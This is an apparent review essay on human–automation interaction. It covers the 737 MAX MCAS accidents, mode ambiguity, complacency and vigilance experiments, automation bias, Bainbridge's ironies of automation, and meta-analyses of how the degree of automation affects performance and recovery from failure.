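Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not also have to deal with the alerts that such a fault causes. The NTSB concluded that multiple alerts can increase workload, and that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as Boeing assumed. According to the findings in SINTEF's presentation, the alerts, repeated activations and frequent radio calls did increase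 the crew's workload, and the crew could not manage it effectively.

Investigators inferred this from the recorded events, since nobody measured the pilots' workload. It is also hard to say how much of that workload came from not knowing about MCAS. The faulty sensor would probably have set off the column shaker and the speed and altitude alerts even without MCAS. MCAS added a series of movements that the crew had to counter and could not easily explain.

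Pilots could still control the aircraft without knowing about MCAS. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, noticed the tail moving and used the cut-out switches. When the captain switched the system back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew finished the flight by adjusting the tail by hand.

Knowing which switches to use was not always enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for pilots and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both are in the appendices to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but the tail was already pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Recorder data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before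 impact. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

### Finding ambiguous modes before an accident

Engineers can look for some mode problems before pilots run into them. Asaf Degani, one of the researchers behind the remote-control example, developed a method that represents a machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The analyst then checks whether the user can predict the next state from what the controls and displays show.

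Andre and Degani apply the method to a mistake Degani made himself. Driving in slow traffic on a wet night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control was on. At his exit he released the pedal, expecting to coast down the slip road and into a bend. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control started driving it again, and he lost control as it surged into a junction that happened to be empty.

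Two different states explain the surprise:

| | Cruise control on, but no speed set | Cruise control set to 40, driver overriding it |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls show | On | On |
| What happens when the driver releases the pedal at 60 | The car keeps slowing down | The car slows to 40 and then holds that speed |

In general, an interface is ambiguous if there are two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and an action *a* such that

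display(*s*₁) = display(*s*₂), but result(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ result(*s*₂, *a*).

Even a driver who understood the cruise control perfectly could not tell from the controls which result to expect. A light that came on whenever a speed was set and ready to take effect would remove the ambiguity.

The method ignores memory because Andre and Degani think a user should not have to remember earlier actions to know a machine's state. It therefore identifies where errors are possible, but not how often people will make them. An interface can also pass and still confuse people. During take-off, the 737-300's display shows one mode below 64 knots and another above it, so a pilot who knew the rules could always tell whether the throttles would advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots still gave an incomplete answer. A clearer display would help them little unless it also explained what the mode does.

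A whole cockpit has too many combinations of modes to check by hand. Rosenkrans describes a project in which NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used software to search a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. The search found hidden modes, ignored commands, and unintended side effects. Designers could correct such faults before building the system, but they would still need to test with pilots whether the corrected version was easy to follow.

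### Have newer cockpits reduced the problem?

In 2006 the FAA tightened its rule on flight guidance systems, which it had not amended since 1964. In its guidance, the agency now asks manufacturers to avoid knobs that pilots could mistake for each other, and to draw attention to a newly active mode, for instance by flashing its name for ten seconds. A working group of US officials and industry experts reported that design and training had improved greatly over the previous decade, but that incident reports still showed crews having difficulty with the automation.

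Boeing researchers went further and designed an experimental system with only seven modes. Its displays use plain descriptions of the flight path, such as "climb" and "left turn". The same modes cover the whole flight, including landing. A pilot would have much less to learn, but Rosenkrans does not report any test of whether pilots made fewer mode errors with it.

Automatic mode changes can still leave more recent aircraft with the wrong target for vertical speed. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* advises pilots about this problem on aircraft as recent as the A350 and A380. On these types, a value that the pilot selects in advance stays in memory for 45 seconds, compared with ten on some older Airbus models. Pilots can therefore prepare a descent earlier, but they also have to remember for longer that a value is stored.

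The advice shows that the problem persists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Accident numbers are a poor guide too, because pilots usually catch these misunderstandings before they do harm, as Woods and Sarter point out. A better test would be to repeat the 1993 study in a newer cockpit, with the same kinds of questions and a measure of workload.

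## Why people miss failures in automation they are monitoring

Many of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator did not know what their automation would do next, but people also miss failures in simple automation that they know is imperfect. Accident investigators often call this complacency, which here means monitoring automation less than the situation requires, so that failures go unnoticed. The psychologist Earl Wiener defined it in 1981 as a state with "a low index of suspicion". *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that Wiener called for research on complacency because the word appeared so often in accident analyses and incident reports.

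### A computer that missed some of the faults

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, people did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults, though the computer handled most of the fault detection.

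*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in more detail. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. If the computer caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. Anyone who watched only the lights would miss every fault the computer missed.

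The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, each worked with one of four schedules:

| Schedule | Faults the computer caught, out of 16 | Faults left to the person every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable, starting high | 14 and 9, alternating every ten minutes | 2 and 7, alternating |
| Variable, starting low | 9 and 14, alternating every ten minutes | 7 and 2, alternating |

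Everyone did four 30-minute sessions, and in the last 20 minutes of the final session the computer caught no faults. The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the variable group did significantly better in every ten-minute block, and from the fifth block onwards they caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the computer missed. According to the 1993 paper, the difference between the groups became clear at about 20 minutes.

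In the 1992 study, both the constant and variable groups caught most of the faults during practice, when they watched the gauges without the computer's help. With the computer helping, detection under constant automation started low and stayed low, while the variable groups improved. The drop therefore seems to have come soon after the computer took over, so the results don't quite show that steady automation gradually made people less attentive.

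People whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. When the computer stopped working altogether, people whose computer had missed faults at a constant rate improved but still didn't catch up with the others. The groups did about equally well at tracking and at managing the fuel, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work.

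In the other experiment, the gauges were the only task. People caught the faults very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. The other tasks were therefore an essential part of the problem. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman later tested whether people missed faults because the gauges were off to one side. Prinzel reports that they moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and people still missed faults.

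Faults were much more frequent in these experiments than in most real automation. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore tested people with only one automation failure in a half-hour session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

Monitoring does not always get worse with time. In an earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, people did a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that failed once early in a two-hour session and once late. They responded slowly to the early failure but faster to the late one. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency had not developed because the session was fairly short and people had no other task. The early failure may also have made people watch for another, which cannot happen when the aid fails only once.

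### Uncertainty that keeps people watching

Supervisors can monitor automation better when its reliability varies, because someone who cannot tell how well the computer will do in the next ten minutes has a good reason to keep checking. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an impression of a device when they first encounter it, and do not reconsider it as long as the device keeps behaving in the same way. A consistently mediocre computer gives them as little reason to reconsider as a consistently good one, which would explain why the level of reliability mattered so little.

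Uncertainty can increase both monitoring load and detection of failures. The increase in load is inferred, since the 1992 report contains no workload ratings or eye-movement data, and people with variable automation showed no sign of strain in their other tasks.

The participants understood the computer's authority and were uncertain only about its reliability, which determined how often they would have to step in. The researchers told them that the computer would handle the gauges but miss some faults, which they would have to catch themselves. The keys did not work while the computer was correcting a fault, so a participant and the computer could not both act on it.

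When a pointer moves, a person who is unsure about authority may not know whether the computer is allowed to move it or whether a colleague is already dealing with it. Looking at the gauge more often does not answer either question. The person has to ask someone, search the manual or wait, and meanwhile is not watching the other gauges. There is therefore little reason to expect unclear authority to improve detection as variable reliability did in the complacency experiments. Those experiments did not vary how clearly people knew who was supposed to do what, so a test would have to vary that while holding reliability constant.

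Making automation erratic on purpose would be a poor remedy. The variable computer caught an average of 11.5 out of 16 faults, so it would miss about 281 in every 1,000. A person who caught 80 per cent of those would leave about 56 uncorrected. A computer that caught 99 per cent would leave ten, even if nobody monitored it.

Automation can also become less reliable without anyone intending it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started out 75 or 90 per cent reliable and sometimes got worse without warning. People had to infer the change from the aid's errors, which is hard even with perfect statistical reasoning. An aid that is 90 per cent reliable makes an average of two errors in 20 decisions, and one that is 80 per cent reliable makes four. But the better aid will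 make four or more errors by chance in about 13 per cent of 20-decision runs, so a supervisor who reacted to four errors would often do so when the aid's reliability had not changed.

### The strain of sustained watching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed more targets as their watch went on. Mackworth had people watch a hand that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. Within half an hour they were missing more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many long attributed it to low arousal in a task that was too easy.

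Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) conclude in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high and report more stress afterwards than before. Blood flow in the brain declines as detection declines. People also miss more when the task becomes harder, for example when they have more events to inspect each minute.

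If so, a supervisor can have a heavy monitoring load while taking no visible action. An engineer who counted only the supervisor's actions, as in some simulations of divided authority, would record this time as rest.

Young and Stanton had offered a different explanation in *Attention and automation*. They proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it, so a supervisor who has had little to do is less able to cope when something goes wrong. High workload ratings do not rule this out, since a bored person who keeps forcing their attention back to the screen would also report effort and frustration. But the theory does not as easily explain why people do worse when there is more to inspect.

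The dispute matters because the two explanations suggest opposite remedies. People exhausted by watching need shorter watches or fewer things to watch, while people with too little to do need more work. The 1993 experiments are a reason for caution about adding work, since people caught faults when monitoring was their only task but missed them when they also had to handle tracking and fuel management. But those tasks had nothing to do with the gauges, and extra work that required people to use the gauge readings might have had a better effect.

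The 1993 results also differ from the usual vigilance decrement, because people who had only the gauges to watch did very well throughout. This may be because a displaced pointer stayed in view for up to ten seconds, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments are often brief or faint. An operator who misses a faint signal after an hour of watching nothing else may need different help from a pilot who misses an obvious one while talking on the radio.

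Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. Their paper is a theoretical commentary, but few researchers on either side of the dispute would claim that a person can monitor a system indefinitely without a lapse. A system that is safe only if its supervisor notices every failure therefore has a flaw that better selection or training of supervisors cannot remove.

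### Competition for attention

Incident reports also suggest that people often miss failures because other tasks distract them. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which US pilots and controllers report their own mistakes. Failure to monitor was the most common kind of lapse in situation awareness, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft losing height.

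People choose what to report, and they may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they trusted the machine too much. The two reasons are also hard to separate, because a pilot who trusts the autopilot is more willing to turn to another job.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) presents a model of how monitoring declines. Reliable, consistent automation and a trusting attitude make a person more inclined to leave the machine unchecked. When other tasks compete for attention, the person then gives the machine less attention and knows less about what it is doing. If the machine works properly, the inattention does no harm, and the person has more reason to repeat it. If the machine fails, the person may miss the failure, and trusts the machine less afterwards. Under this model, a supervisor can gradually become less attentive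 over months of good results without deciding to stop monitoring.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Their model helps explain why, since each hour a pilot spends with a working autopilot adds to the evidence that checking is unnecessary.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review also covers automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. This can lead to errors of omission, such as when an air traffic controller misses a conflict because an aid fails to warn of it. It can also lead to errors of commission, such as when the controller follows the aid's recommendation to turn an aircraft towards another. Researchers usually studied complacency in people watching a process and automation bias in people receiving advice, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both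 depend on how people allocate attention.

Research has found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore cannot assume that a second person will catch what the first misses, particularly if both are looking at the same recommendation.

### When a miss is evidence of complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers identified complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. A miss therefore proves complacency only if the person was looking less often than was optimal. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

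The 1993 experiment shows how much this matters. Each fault that the computer missed lasted ten seconds. If a person looks at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises a fault at a glance, then for intervals of ten seconds or more

chance of catching a fault = 10 / seconds between looks.

| Seconds between looks | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 33% |

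If the other tasks are so demanding that checking every 15 seconds is best, a person who monitors perfectly will still miss a third of the faults. Someone who checks every 30 seconds is complacent by this standard, even if they happen to catch every fault in a short test. The experimenters had not worked out a best interval, and they had told people to focus on tracking and fuel management, so some of the people who missed faults may have been following instructions.

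In the comparison between groups, people with variable automation caught more faults without doing worse at anything else, so the others could probably have looked more often with little harm to their other work. The extra looks may still have taken effort that neither task measured.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the missing standard for a flight simulation of this kind. It scores each way of dividing attention and calculates which is best. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

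Eye-tracking provides better evidence of reduced monitoring than a missed failure alone, because it measures more directly where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid, and their eye movements suggested that they had been paying less attention to the radar. This does not establish that they looked at the radar too little, because the aid gave them a good reason to spend some of their time elsewhere.

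People can also look without noticing what is wrong, as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots did when they overlooked the missing guidance symbols right in front of them.

A standard for adequate checking is easier to set when a person has to verify a specific recommendation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and recorded which readings they checked before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings were necessary, so they could tell when someone had checked too few, and they found that many people had. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though the training did not eliminate the problem. This is consistent with the finding about practice, because ordinary practice with a reliable machine includes few failures.

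A written procedure can also set the standard for how much checking is enough. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed after taking off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had not used the checklist that required them to confirm that the wing flaps and slats were extended, and the automatic take-off warning did not sound. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. The crew checked less than the procedure required, but that does not establish whether they did so because they trusted the warning, since people also skip checklists for other reasons, such as interruptions.

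Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure this tendency, with statements such as "People save time by using automatic teller machines". Gawron describes a study in which 40 students took the questionnaire and then did the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiment. Students with high scores were worse both at monitoring the automation and at tracking, which they did by hand. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore partly measure general inattention, so an employer who used it to select supervisors could not be sure that it measured anything specific to automation.

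### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Missing a failure is only one way in which people and automation can work badly together. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms, which are easiest to follow with the air traffic controller's aid:

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A person chooses to switch automation on or off | The controller turns the aid on when traffic becomes heavy |
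| Misuse | A person relies on automation too much | The controller stops looking for conflicts that the aid has not flagged |
| Disuse | A person neglects or underuses automation | The controller ignores the aid's warnings |
| Abuse | Designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how people will perform | The airport installs the aid and gives the controller more aircraft, without checking whether anyone can still catch what the aid misses |

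Disuse of an automated aid is often a reasonable response to false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, and that the aid detects all ten but also gives a false warning for 1 per cent of the other pairs. It will give about 100 false warnings, so only one warning in eleven will be real. Users can therefore learn to ignore an aid even if it is right 99 per cent of the time. Parasuraman and Riley think this often happens because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the real event is.

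The same automation can produce misuse in one person and disuse in another. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people kept a marker on target while also sorting letters from numbers, and could choose to let a computer do the sorting. Only 35 per cent of the students used the automation under normal conditions, and 50 per cent used it when the workload was high. In a later experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. A designer who encouraged trust to overcome the students' reluctance could have made the pilots' overreliance worse.

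With automation abuse, the mistake comes before the operator starts work. Parasuraman and Riley write that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation, and that it can lead to both misuse and disuse. The operator gets whatever tasks the engineers did not automate, which usually include watching the machine and handling what it cannot. Feigh and Pritchett warned that these leftover tasks may not form a coherent job.

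Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. In a chemical plant, for example, the computer may handle normal running and shutdown, while operators start the plant up and deal with abnormal conditions by hand. The operators then do the hardest parts of the job after long periods of watching the computer do the easy ones, during which they may have lost some of the skill they need.

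Participants in the 1993 experiment did a small version of this job. The computer did most of the gauge monitoring, while the participants did two unrelated tasks and had to catch any faults the computer missed. The green light did not help them find those faults. A different design could have shown when the computer last checked each gauge, or assigned two gauges to the person and the other two to the computer. Either design might have worked better than telling people to pay more attention, but the experiment did not test them.

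## How the degree of automation affects workload and recovery from failure

When an automated system fails, the operator has to notice the failure and then take over from the machine. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes both tasks harder because it removes the practice they require.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's "ironies" are results opposite to what the designers wanted. One arises because designers often leave manual control in an emergency to the operator, whose skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has spent a long time watching a computer run the process may take over like a beginner. If the output then swings up and down, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant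 is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Takeovers also tend to need more skill than ordinary running, because they usually happen when something has already gone wrong.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from a computer must act before building up that picture.

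Monitoring is difficult partly because a computer can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, the computer may open the inlet valve a little further every hour, and the level will look normal until the valve is fully open. The operator also cannot check every decision of a computer that was installed because it decides faster, and on more information, than a person can. At best the operator can judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

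As remedies, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training would have to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

This argument is based mainly on how process plants work. It implies that the more work a machine has been doing, the worse people will cope when it fails. Researchers can test this prediction by giving people different amounts of automation and then taking it away.

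### After the expert system fails

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how the degree of automation affects recovery from failure. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty operators have in taking over by hand when an automated system fails. Endsley and Kiris attributed it to fading skills and poor situation awareness. They suggested that situation awareness suffers because operators watch less closely, process information passively instead of actively, and get different feedback from the machine.

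Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements for making navigation decisions, from working unaided to leaving everything to an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause. Someone who only reviews a route may understand the situation less well than someone who had to choose it. Bainbridge's explanation, that skills fade, seems less natural here because a single experiment gives them little time to do so.

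Carrying out actions, as well as choosing them, may keep a person ready to take over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task that changed as they worked. People had trouble returning to manual work mainly after automation had carried out the actions for them.

### Three aids for one life-support system

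Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated choosing an action from carrying it out more cleanly. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, set off an alarm. The student then had to find the cause and send the right repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student or the automation had to keep the oxygen or pressure within limits.

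One group of 14 worked without an aid throughout. The other three groups worked by hand for the first 40-minute block, used an aid for the next three, and worked by hand again in the fifth. Each block had six faults, and the fourth ended with a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed.

| What the aid did | Time to send the right repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
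|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and listed the necessary actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Did both, and carried out the actions if the student approved | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

All three aids helped when their diagnoses were correct, and the most automated one helped most. The wrong diagnosis misled students in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

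When the students lost their aids in the fifth block, no group had become worse at diagnosing faults. Students who had been carrying out the actions themselves kept the oxygen within limits much better than in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and the contrast emerged when they combined the two less automated groups. But it fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because the skill that did not improve was the one those students had stopped practising.

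### Combining eighteen experiments

A group of 14 is small, and individual experiments on this question disagree. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined the results of 18 experiments, including the three described above. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

They first ranked the arrangements within each experiment. Working by hand scored 0. An aid ranked higher if it did more of the work at one of the four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), if it worked at a later stage, or if it covered more stages. These rules can't rank an aid that does a little at a late stage against one that does a lot at an early stage, but none of the experiments compared two such aids.

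They then ranked the outcomes, counting only statistically significant differences and treating everything else as a tie. Finally they calculated how well the two rankings matched, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. It compares the arrangements two at a time:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in outcome).

The life-support experiment had four arrangements, which make six pairs. More automation went with better routine performance in five of them, and the two less automated aids tied. Tau is therefore 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

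| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | Direction in the individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no clear change |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 1 better, 3 no clear change |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 no clear change |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 2 better, 4 no clear change |

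Onnasch and colleagues concluded that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The average effect on workload was not statistically significant, and the average effect on situation awareness was only just significant.

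Tau also measures only how consistently the rankings match, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. A large effect counts as no effect if the experiment was too small for it to reach significance.

The method can make a difference between some automation and none look like an effect of degree. For situation awareness, Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of having lost track of the situation. In the life-support experiment, students with any of the three aids did this more often than students without one, while the three aided groups tied. All three comparisons with the unaided group therefore count against automation, and tau is −3/√(6 × 3) = −0.71. The experiment gives no sign that a more automated aid misled people more often than a less automated one, even though this tau looks like a strong effect of degree.

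### A turning point between analysis and choice

Onnasch and colleagues thought that the harm was concentrated at the point on the scale where the machine moves from analysing the situation to selecting actions. An aid that reports a leaking valve leaves the person to work out a response, unless it also recommends one. Psychologists have found that people remember things better if they produce them themselves, and Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action similarly helps a person keep track of the situation.

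To test the idea, they separately analyzed the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this line. The average for routine performance rose from 0.51 to 0.68, and the average for performance after a breakdown fell from −0.34 to −0.90.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own research group. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students who received recommendations recovered as well as those who received only a diagnosis, but recovery suffered when the aid also carried out the actions. Manzey and colleagues point out that Endsley and Kiris's expert system did the most harm in a similar arrangement, when it acted with the person's consent. The evidence on recovery therefore fits a turning point between choosing an action and carrying it out at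 least as well as an earlier one.

The evidence for the original turning point is better when the machine keeps running but gives wrong advice. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, airline pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail, which require different responses. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found something similar in a simulated military command task, where wrong advice hurt performance most when the aid had named a single best option.

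Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with an earlier version of the life-support task. They compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them in time. People recovered better after working with the more automated aid, and they had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. Checking a recommendation before approving it delays the repair, whereas checking during a fixed veto period does not. Manzey and colleagues warn that time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that how a person authorizes actions can matter as much as the degree of automation.

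Onnasch and colleagues doubt that there is a safe intermediate level of automation, which many designers had hoped would reduce workload while leaving enough manual work to keep people ready. They doubt it because each increase in automation seems to add some risk. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern. This advice is sensible for a life-support system, and it holds whichever of the two turning points is correct.

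### Do the predictions hold for experts?

Students did most of the work in these experiments, often after only a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the results therefore do not apply to complex professional work. They picked out the four experiments that had used other participants, and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. A dash means that the experiment did not measure the outcome:

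| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Rated workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning routes for drones | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel scheduling several drones | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots dealing with ice | 1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

The nuclear result is the hardest to reconcile with the trade-off. Operators followed procedures at four levels of automation. Higher levels had a large positive effect on their situation awareness but no clear effect on their performance or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning see little evidence in the table of a general rule that designers could use. They add that excluding these studies would probably make the levels model look more accurate, but only for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

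The table is much weaker evidence about recovery, because only the air traffic controllers faced a breakdown. It also omits the harm that wrong advice did to the airline pilots, who were professionals in a realistic simulator. Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but they had little chance of detecting a difference because they had so few expert studies, only one of which measured recovery.

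Jamieson and Skraaning replied to Kaber's proposal to describe levels of automation in more detail. By their account, he accepted that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, that research should move from artificial tasks to the problems designers face, and that descriptions of levels are of little use to designers if nobody can connect them to how people perform.

Jamieson and Skraaning use that concession against him, arguing that a more detailed model needs more data to test it. They cite a 1985 warning that the data needed to divide work in this way did not exist and probably never would. They also believe that complex plants differ in kind from simple tasks and behave in ways that no one can deduce from a general model. They would prefer to build and test prototypes in realistic settings and draw design principles from the results.

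The trade-off explains why students in many laboratories did better with more automation and often did worse after losing it. It does not explain why nuclear operators became more aware of their plant, or why people routing drones did worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's view is consistent with both of these results, since they expect results to depend on the particular system. But their view does not explain the pattern among students, and a designer cannot use it to predict results in a new control room.

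Bainbridge's paper suggests one way to reconcile the findings. She worried that the operators of her day were still relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have. If today's experts also rely on such skills, a short simulator session would show little harm even if automation will eventually cause a lot. Manzey and colleagues similarly caution that laboratory experiments last hours, while the effects they try to reproduce take months or years to develop at work. To test this explanation, researchers would have to follow operators over a long period and test their recovery repeatedly.

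### Why a low workload rating can mislead

Students using the most automated of the three life-support aids reported the largest drop in workload. But they needed to check its diagnoses as much as students using the other two did, because all three aids gave the same diagnoses and the students knew these could be wrong. For the most complex faults, a proper check meant looking at two readings and then trying two control actions to rule out a similar fault. Students with the most automated aid usually looked at the readings but tended to skip the control actions.

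Their lower ratings could therefore reflect less work, less checking, or both. These students sent the right repair order about seven seconds sooner than the others, which saved them some 45 seconds over the six faults in a block. The aid took over as much as six minutes of manual control during the repairs, so most of the relief probably came from work that the aid removed. A similar drop in the ratings would be much more worrying in a job that consists almost entirely of checking, because the person would have little other work to stop doing.

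Workload ratings can also stay the same while monitoring gets worse. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, situation awareness fell as automation increased, but rated workload did not clearly change. Conscientious monitoring can also cancel out the benefit of an aid. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves while also having to check the computer.

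Records of what people look at can also mislead. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the wrong diagnosis and asked what people had seen. Of the 11 who had followed it, six had not checked everything, four had checked everything but could not correctly recall the readings, and one knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

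The second experiment also showed that monitoring can vary when the aid stays the same. Half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. They then checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among the others. Two of these 44 students followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 others. Their trust recovered slowly over the next 20 or so faults, but they kept checking.

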